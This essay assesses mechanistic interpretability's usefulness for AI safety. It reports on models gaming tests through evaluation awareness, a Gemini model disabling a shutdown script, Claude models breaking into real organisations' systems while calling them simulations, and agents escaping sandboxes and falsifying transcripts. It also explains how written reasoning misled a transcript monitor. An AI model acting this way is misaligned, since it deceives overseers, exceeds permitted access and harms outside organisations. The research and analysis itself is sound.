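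People could have this worry without looking inside the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Measuring the effect was harder. Anthropic could have discarded every run in which the model mentioned a test, but that would have left fewer than 20 of the 100, and the model might have recognised some of those as tests without saying so. More convincing scenarios would also help, but they take a lot of work to write. Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted that the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easier ways to produce them.

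Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the model's test awareness instead. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early training snapshot with the finished model. On the misbehaviour tests, features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text had become much more active. The team then collected 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features. For the other four, they took pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one, and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first. They steered the model away from each direction in turn and reran the tests.

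| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the invented scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but most raised misbehaviour to only 1–5%, or not at all. As a control, the team steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the 8–9% misbehaviour rate wasn't just the result of disturbing the model strongly enough.

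DeepMind's team later described this as interpretability researchers repairing tests that had been measuring awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic claimed only that awareness explained part of the improvement over earlier models. The table supports Anthropic's claim. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than its predecessor, and the largest effect came from scenarios very similar to ones used in training, which the model could presumably recognize most easily.

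The 8% figure also doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the team adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. A direction for "this is fictional" might also carry something about behaving ethically, and subtracting it would then remove some of that too. Anthropic thought this was unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features referred to good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out. Steering may also have slightly impaired the model's reasoning, since in one run the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that normally comes before such an act.

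The autoencoder features had no clear advantage over the prompt pairs. In a second experiment with longer, automated audits, one direction of each type stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. DeepMind's team admitted that a year earlier it would have predicted that autoencoders would do better. The experiment wasn't designed to compare the two methods, and the directions from prompt pairs varied in length, so the strengths weren't matched. But anyone with access to the activations can make a direction from a prompt pair by subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's, so an autoencoder has to be much better to be worth training. The autoencoder was mainly useful for showing that representations of fakeness had grown during training, which was consistent with the model's increasingly frequent remarks about tests.

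This is still the best counterexample to the strict charge. The problem was real, asking the model to forget about tests wouldn't have worked, and DeepMind's team couldn't think of another method it expected to do better. It is a weaker success for mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour without working out how it recognises a test or how recognition leads to restraint. DeepMind's team classed the project as using model internals for control rather than understanding.

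### Gemini and the shutdown script

DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes seemed to resist being switched off, and whether the cause was a drive for self-preservation or something more mundane. The model was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all. It could prevent this by disabling the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown.

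Applying internal methods to a model as large as Gemini takes a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared confused. It had been told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, couldn't do both, and sometimes put the task first. The researchers reworded the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

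The people who reported this result had spent years building tools to study model internals, but mechanistic interpretability contributed nothing to it. Their evidence was stronger than a plausible reading of the transcript alone, because the reading implied that one change to the prompt would remove the behaviour, and it did.

The explanation may not cover other models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team had no access to those models' internals and could only speculate that training on programming had taught them to treat a script in their way as a puzzle. Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour, and Lindsey's team thought newer models were doing this less.

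### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an attempt to read what a model doesn't write down. They rebuild activations, as sparse autoencoders do, but from a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features. Training one takes three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes some text. The researchers record an activation **h** from one token.
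2. The verbaliser receives **h** in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate **ĥ** of the original activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the second and third copies, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, together to minimise ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. If a description z leaves out something important about **h**, the reconstructor can only guess it. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

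That objective doesn't require z to be readable or true, so the two copies could invent a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. But the summary instructions had asked Opus to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text, which the team acknowledged introduces unknown biases. The descriptions would probably sound like thoughts whether or not the activations resemble them.

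Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have suggested it. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This made them suspect that the training data included foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their answers had not, and they found such examples when they checked.

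The idea of searching the data for English questions with Russian answers came from the descriptions. Anyone could have run that search without an autoencoder, but they would first have had to think of it. This was a modest contribution to a real problem, which the bad data independently confirmed.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The descriptions are quicker to produce than an attribution graph but less reliable, and a graph made with Anthropic's circuit-tracing methods supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, and the team took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to mislead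 anyone.

### Whether the descriptions are true

The tool's most striking results concern the model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in the tool's descriptions for 16% of runs in a test of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while programming. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in conversations with real users.

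A run counted as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that referred to a test. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 200 would flag 22% of runs (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) even if none showed awareness. But the real conversations and 50 internal programming sessions went through the same procedure, and it flagged two of the programming sessions, both of which were discussions about designing tests. Random errors therefore can't account for most of the 16% and 26%.

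Because these figures can't be checked against what the model actually believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when they did things that should change the belief. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measure on all six test sets they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it the same on all 11 sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The team concluded that the measure is useful for comparing tests, but that 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test a fifth of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the tool detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright.

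A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, and the team conceded that this or a linear probe might work. They preferred their verbaliser because it uses only a single activation, whereas a model answering a question can draw fresh inferences from the whole conversation, and a deceptive one can lie. This is a sensible argument, but comparing the methods on the same transcripts would be more convincing.

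The descriptions also include invented details. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The team tested the tool in five settings where the truth is known, and it improved during training in all of them. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task, and a language model that read the original text would probably have done well in every setting. The rate of false statements about the text was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens.

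These checks all concern what the text contained. The claims that matter for safety are about what the model was inferring or intending. Nobody has known answers to check those claims against, and the rules of thumb learned from Korean history may not apply to them. When Karvonen's team later used behaviours whose causes were known from experiments, the descriptions didn't help an investigator predict those behaviours.

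The tool did better in Anthropic's hidden-goal game, this time played without access to the training data, as an outside auditor would have to play it. An investigator with the new tool found the model's underlying motive in 12–15% of runs, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. (The success rates from 2025 aren't comparable, because that investigator was a different agent and could search the data.)

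The paper's details both support and qualify that result. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them. The new tool sometimes named the fictional Oxford study that had taught the model its goal, but only when trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. When trained on a later layer, it missed the motive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. When investigators could search only the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

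Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as fundamentally a "black box, non-mechanistic method". It can't show which part of an activation led to a description, and it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. It is also slow, because at about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Sparse autoencoders take much less compute to run, and Anthropic used their features to monitor samples of Claude Mythos Preview's training, according to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the model's system card.

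### The inquiry into Anthropic's break-ins

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Because they kept describing their surroundings as a simulation, Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The incidents gave Anthropic an urgent reason to find out what the models believed.

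In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thought the models had been reckless and biased towards evidence that let them continue.

Most of the case for this came from behavioural experiments. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly stated in its reasoning that the evidence it saw came from real systems only about 1% of the time. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of that evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The researchers also replayed a decision point with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that possibility more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of replays, but went ahead about as often as before. It stopped only when given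 an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet.

The internal evidence supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated (19%), the natural language autoencoder's description suggested that they were real. A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. Neither figure shows that the model knew its surroundings were real. The 19% would be more informative alongside the rate for a run that really was simulated.

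Researchers also questioned copies of the model partway through the incident. In 4% of the 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases about rationalising or building a justification. Anthropic pointed out that these phrases might only summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

Results from a second model were similarly suggestive. It had said it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on in 210 of 225 answers, and ten of those 210 showed the rationalisation signal. The signal appeared in none of the answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if those were only the remaining 15 answers, a signal that appears about 5% of the time would be absent from all of them nearly half the time by chance.

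Anthropic called the internal results inconclusive on their own. It most trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although too much trust in written reasoning had caused the mistake in July. But the replays and the separate copies, both black-box methods, did more to correct that mistake than the internal tools did.

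Written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic also applied the probe classifiers from its cybersecurity safeguards to the models' actions, and these flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents. They also flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet. The probes detect hacking in general, which the tests had asked for, so they couldn't have distinguished an authorised exercise from one that had gone wrong.

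### Probes as cheap monitors

Probes have the clearest record of everyday use. Companies want to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and the standard method is to have a second language model read each conversation. This works, but the separate classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations the model has already computed to answer.

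DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment had suggested that probes would be good at this. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, then described what it took to make them work in a product. Their task was to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the many similar requests from programmers and defenders. The main obstacle was length. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores:

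score = (1/n) Σ **w**·**h**ⱼ

Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +10 each and all others score −1. In a request of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, and the probe raises an alarm. If the same 20 tokens appear in a document of 10,000, the average is (200 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.98, and the probe misses them. Training on long documents would help, but it costs over ten times as much. The team instead averaged the scores over short windows, ten tokens wide by default, and used the highest average. In this example, the probe would then find the harmful passage in a document of any length.

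The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones (about 8% of the total) to Gemini, had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in the public version of Gemini.

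Anthropic's researchers reached a similar design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 flags exchanges for a closer look, and a separate small classifier then scores those. The final decision is based on the average of the two scores. The combination used less compute and was harder to fool.

An internal method has thus proved cheaper than the ordinary one for a problem that companies have every day. However, Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements did little against attackers who adapted their wording until something got through, and that unfamiliar jailbreaks remained a problem. A probe also detects only what someone has labelled in advance, so it wouldn't have found Opus 4.6's faulty translations.

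By Marks's rule, this doesn't count as a success for mechanistic interpretability, because the probes only classify. The field's researchers have a better claim to credit, since Nanda and Conmy both worked on the Gemini probes. The selected design also builds on the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced that probe a year earlier as a baseline, to test whether sparse autoencoders could outperform it.

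## Whether practical usefulness is the right test

Some critics went on from the field's poor practical record to argue that its researchers should be doing something else. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who really understands part of a model should be able to do some measurable task better because of it, today.
2. After years of work, mechanistic interpretability has seldom let anyone do so.
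3. People who want to make AI safer should therefore put their effort elsewhere.

The conclusion also assumes that poor results so far predict poor results later, though critics often left this unstated. Much of the disagreement since 2023 has been about that assumption, because many defenders of the field accept most of the evidence about its record.

### The dispute in 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's August 2023 essay was the fullest early version of the argument. It opens with an awkward moment when, after Segerie's talk on the risks of AI and a presentation on interpretability, someone in the audience asked what the point of interpretability was.

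Nanda had earlier published a long list of ways interpretability might reduce those risks, such as catching deceptive models in an audit or helping people predict what future systems would do. Segerie went through the list and argued that nearly every goal on it was easier to reach by some other method. For instance, he thought keeping models reasoning in text that people can read was a more promising way to guard against deception. He also thought that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, and that a deeper understanding of networks might help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

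Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical benefits. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a use in advance. But the same argument would defend almost any project driven by curiosity, including the many that led nowhere, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between interpretability and other attempts at a science of neural networks.

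Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the work on narrower grounds, as a bet on new affordances, meaning things nobody can do at present. If that is the bet, it isn't surprising that today's tools do worse than established methods on established tasks. The bet would succeed if someone could, for example, distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one that behaves identically. The poor results are still some evidence against it, since a tool that has trouble finding a concept everyone can label seems unlikely to find a hidden one soon.

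Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his own essay and withdrew part of it. He now thought interpretability was more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, a family of methods that read and steer activations along directions for chosen concepts. He stood by what he had written about priorities. A few months later, DeepMind's team published its disappointing results on harmful intent and cut back its work on autoencoders. His argument from representation engineering has held up better, since companies now use probes and steering vectors, which are closely related to it.

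### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues announced the team's move to pragmatic interpretability, describing a way of working as well as a change of topic. They said a project should have a "North Star", a goal that connects directly to powerful AI going well, and a proxy task that tracks progress towards it on today's models. In the case of Gemini and the shutdown script, the North Star was being able to tell whether alarming behaviour comes from bad goals or has a harmless explanation. The proxy task was to explain Gemini's behaviour in that one case, starting with the simplest methods.

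A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. Lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error failed this test, because the team couldn't say which goal it served.

The team allowed research driven by curiosity but set a time limit on it. It advises researchers who are exploring to pause every few days and ask what the main idea is. The team itself aims to have a good indication within two weeks of whether a direction is working. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task on which their findings make a difference, and they may choose that task after they have finished exploring. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, again with a fixed limit.

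This standard is looser than Casper's. He wanted tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, while the DeepMind team also accepts a correct prediction, such as "if my explanation is right, this intervention will have that effect", as long as the thing explained matters for safety. The team's test for projects that offer a new method is closer to Casper's, and it calls comparison with baselines crucial for them.

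The team also said its work was no longer mechanistic interpretability, and described its new scope as anything that involves either understanding a model or working with its internals. That includes reading a model's written reasoning, which aims at understanding, and using a probe to catch misuse, which relies on internals. The team no longer expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous.

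Nanda, Smith and their colleagues thanked nine people, including Casper, Marks, Potts and Lindsey, for making these points earlier and influencing their thinking. They separately thanked Shah for being right about many of the points well before they were. So Casper influenced the team by its own account, though nobody can say how much of the change was due to him.

They thought reverse-engineering should be one bet among many, and didn't ask anyone else to abandon it. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were giving up. They had given up on completely reverse-engineering a network, but thought that making AI safe didn't require it.

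### Does understanding have to help today?

Ngo objected again in the comments under the team's announcement. He was sceptical of asking researchers to name a theory of change, weigh their comparative advantage, or prefer work that proves useful within ten years. He asked readers, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for marginal improvements, and that everyone seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence. After some pushback, he clarified that pragmatic interpretability wasn't his main target and was more principled than much of what he had in mind.

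The team had already accepted in its announcement that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and said its members disagreed about how much priority to give it. But the team expected the field to do too much of this research, because researchers enjoy it most. Shah replied to Ngo that some people simply believe marginal approaches can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of the world's progress has come from such approaches.

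Newton is an awkward example for Ngo, because people could test his mechanics long before they had much use for it. In 1705 Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. A prediction like that would nearly satisfy the DeepMind team, but they also require the thing predicted to bear on AI safety. Ngo's argument counts mainly against that second requirement.

The time limit also raises the question of whether great ideas look promising early. Suppose one idea in 20 is great, and two weeks of work produces encouraging signs for 80% of the great ideas and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 ideas, four of the five great ones and 19 of the other 95 will look encouraging. A researcher who continues only with those 23 raises the chance of working on a great idea from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 6. But if great ideas look no better than the others after two weeks, the trial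 achieves nothing, and a strict researcher will drop most of the great ones. Neither side has data on which case is closer to the truth in interpretability. The team allows longer limits for research that naturally takes longer, such as designing new architectures, and says researchers can continue past a limit if they do so deliberately.

Ngo and Gao drew opposite lessons from the history of AI. Ngo thought that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning put this on hold in favour of numbers that were easier to measure. Gao saw encouragement in the same history, because people who build more capable models have made great progress with imperfect measures, despite never having a watertight definition of general intelligence. If both are right about the history, it is a warning for anyone whose goal is understanding, since the field progressed rapidly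 by following measures of something else.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for understanding mainly by analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print messages, but each message reveals little and together they may mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state, so the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help answer questions that a model's behaviour can't easily settle, such as whether it is scheming.

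Investigations so far have mostly not supported the debugger comparison, appealing as it is. Reading Gemini's reasoning and rewording its prompt, the equivalent of printing messages, was enough. In Anthropic's inquiry into its break-ins, replays and fresh copies of the model helped more than the tools that read activations. Gao could correctly reply that nobody has a real debugger for neural networks yet, though this is also the critics' complaint.

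Gao's second argument is that the most dangerous future systems will probably differ a good deal from current models, so he wants knowledge that carries over to them. Someone who knows why a safety method works can expect it to keep working, or at least get some warning before it fails. Knowing only that it works is like fixing broken software by switching settings until the problem goes away. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

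One commenter gave a reason why they might break. Suppose a company has a probe for deception and trains its model until the probe stops firing. The training may have removed the deception, or it may have taught the model to deceive in ways the probe misses. Anyone who uses an interpretability tool to correct a model faces a version of this problem. The commenter thought deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would also help people fix the cause instead of suppressing the signal.

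The DeepMind team, by contrast, expected the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models fairly closely if they arrive soon. It added that anyone who expects otherwise should be less excited about nearly all experimental safety research, not just the pragmatic kind. It also thought that knowledge that will last is hard to pick, and that much of what interpretability researchers study doesn't transfer well. It gave superposition as an example of a topic that had stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Less than a year later, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the main evidence for superposition. Even if he is wrong, the episode suggests that it is hard to know in advance which basic findings will last.

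### How poor the record is

Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, did not dispute that the work seldom helped. In a comment, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since most people do it quietly, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he was already sceptical of it. He blamed the long delay partly on what he called a culture of genius worship around Olah.

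Hendrycks can reasonably claim foresight on the main point. He was a senior author of the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering, so he had backed an alternative that used model internals without tracing mechanisms, and people later found uses for methods of that type. The remark about genius worship is harder to assess. Researchers might have stayed with the programme out of deference to Olah, or because sparse autoencoders kept producing results that looked good on the measures they were using.

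The DeepMind team judged the record more generously, seeing partial progress and some useful applications to safety. It thought these successes came from a highly incomplete understanding of models, and that anything close to complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. If the team is correct, the critics are right to doubt the ambitious goal but wrong to suggest that work toward it was wasted.

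Cammarata's more radical defence is that the field spent years extracting features with a second model when it could have studied the original neurons. If he is right that those neurons were legible all along, most of the disappointing results of 2025 are evidence against using a second model, but not much evidence about what direct study could achieve.

There is a little evidence for this. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without any extra training or labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers alone can miss the difference,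 because a model that has forgotten a fact and a model that is suppressing it both get the question wrong. But the early papers on autoencoders also had a few good results, and Shone and Dunlap's neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

People may also have given internal methods too few chances to prove useful. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Henry points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated, found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation"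 or "interpretability". OpenAI said the main model was no longer available, so nobody could query it afterwards.

Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it. That seems a fair reason not to count the case as a failure of interpretability. But the case also supports those who want simple methods first. OpenAI says the monitor it already used on models' written reasoning would have caught the early signs more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

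### Moving the effort

Even if critics are right about the field's track record, they still have to show that researchers would do more good elsewhere, which depends partly on how many people already work in each area. A late-2025 survey of AI safety research estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working full time in its entry *Reverse engineering*, and 30 to 60 in *Other interpretability*, which includes pragmatic work. These numbers fit the DeepMind team's impression that one more pragmatic researcher would add more than one more reverse-engineer, but they are loose because the second entry also covers theories borrowed from physics. The team also found it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded, since many people talk about it without doing it.

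The commenter who had raised self-repair and negative heads under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also attacked the goal itself by asking what full understanding would be. If it means that one person can answer any question about a large model, the commenter argued, that person would have to hold more detail about the world than a human mind can. If the person only has to answer one question at a time, loading in the relevant detail, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong before they could be sure of it. A defender could settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but the commenter wrote that it was then unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious.

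This is a strong argument against full understanding as a literal goal, which Gao had conceded might be impossible, but a much weaker one for moving people to other work. The commenter liked most of the ambitious research agendas and wanted the field to keep pursuing them as part of its portfolio, because they seemed especially likely to produce new affordances and to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter, who favoured ambitious work, thought that "promising" should mean promising after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The two might well fund the same projects, but they disagree about whether it is wise to describe those projects by a goal that nobody expects to reach.

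Jacob Steinhardt, of Berkeley and the non-profit Transluce, took a position between the two camps in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later the same month. Steinhardt thought the pragmatists were right to tie their work to real behaviour but paid too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. In Steinhardt's view, the ambitious researchers took that structure seriously, but their approach was very indirect and might be impossible. Steinhardt proposed training AI assistants to do the interpreting. In Transluce's version, one part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part receives only that list and answers questions about what the model will do. Training rewards correct answers, so the concepts have to carry information that predicts behaviour.

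Training an assistant on a measurable objective builds the test of usefulness into the method, and the method can scale with computing power instead of human labour. The risk is that people will trust a second model that they don't understand either. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and the activation oracles rest on similar ideas, and both were among the tools that gave Karvonen's investigators no advantage on behaviours nobody had planted. The approach is young and that was one test, but so far training on one objective hasn't guaranteed that the assistant is useful for another.

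### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the most prominent organisation pursuing the ambitious programme. In an April 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. So even at its most ambitious, Anthropic expected understanding models to become useful fairly soon.

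Lindsey's group (five people in late 2025) within the company already worked in a way the DeepMind team recognised as close to its own. The group would pick an interesting question, such as what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" persona, or an odd behaviour, such as Claude's remarks about being tested. Its members then tried features, probes, steering and anything else that seemed likely to help until they thought they understood it. Often, though not always, they could turn the insight into something that worked on a practical task.

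Lindsey and the DeepMind team differed on when to use objective tasks. Lindsey found them useful as a final check but not especially helpful for guiding the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thought Lindsey's group was unusually good at exploratory work, but expected that most researchers would still need stricter limits. The disagreement is sensible, and is more about who is doing the research than about principles. A small group with strong judgement and access to a leading model can explore more freely because it is likely to find something that matters.

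In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the wider team had also moved in this direction. The worry about models that don't write out their reasoning arose because Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and because OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wanted to evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, as well as invent them.

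Models' attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions created the demand for investigations. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision, and Anthropic also has to explain the causes understandably to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also hopes to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which would help before an incident occurs.

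The team still does some basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, alongside monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. But it now describes models' thinking at several levels of abstraction, and it no longer organises its work around trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

The two companies ended up with similar priorities but conceded different things. The DeepMind team admitted to tactical errors, named critics who had been right before it was, and said that its own failures, along with rapid progress in AI, were part of why it changed. Lindsey mainly cited what newer models do and what safety work now requires. A team could accept that explanation and still believe that pursuing full understanding was the right bet in 2023.

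That belief has some merit. According to the DeepMind team, people had theorised for many years about models recognising when they are being tested, but had seen only minor examples before 2025. In 2023 nobody could have shown that interpretability was useful by suppressing this behaviour, because models barely had it. The practical tests Casper proposed that year were reasonable, but other methods already did well on them.

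The newer models also weaken part of the critics' case. Segerie's alternative, reading the models' written reasoning, works less well as models write less of it down, so tools that read activations become more valuable even if they haven't improved. This supports work on internals but not the goal of full understanding, and Anthropic has moved towards that work and away from that goal.

Anthropic's new time horizon also makes its work easier to judge. Research that the team began in December 2026 and expected to matter within 6 to 18 months should have affected real safety work by the middle of 2028. If it hasn't, the team won't be able to defend it by appealing to Newton.
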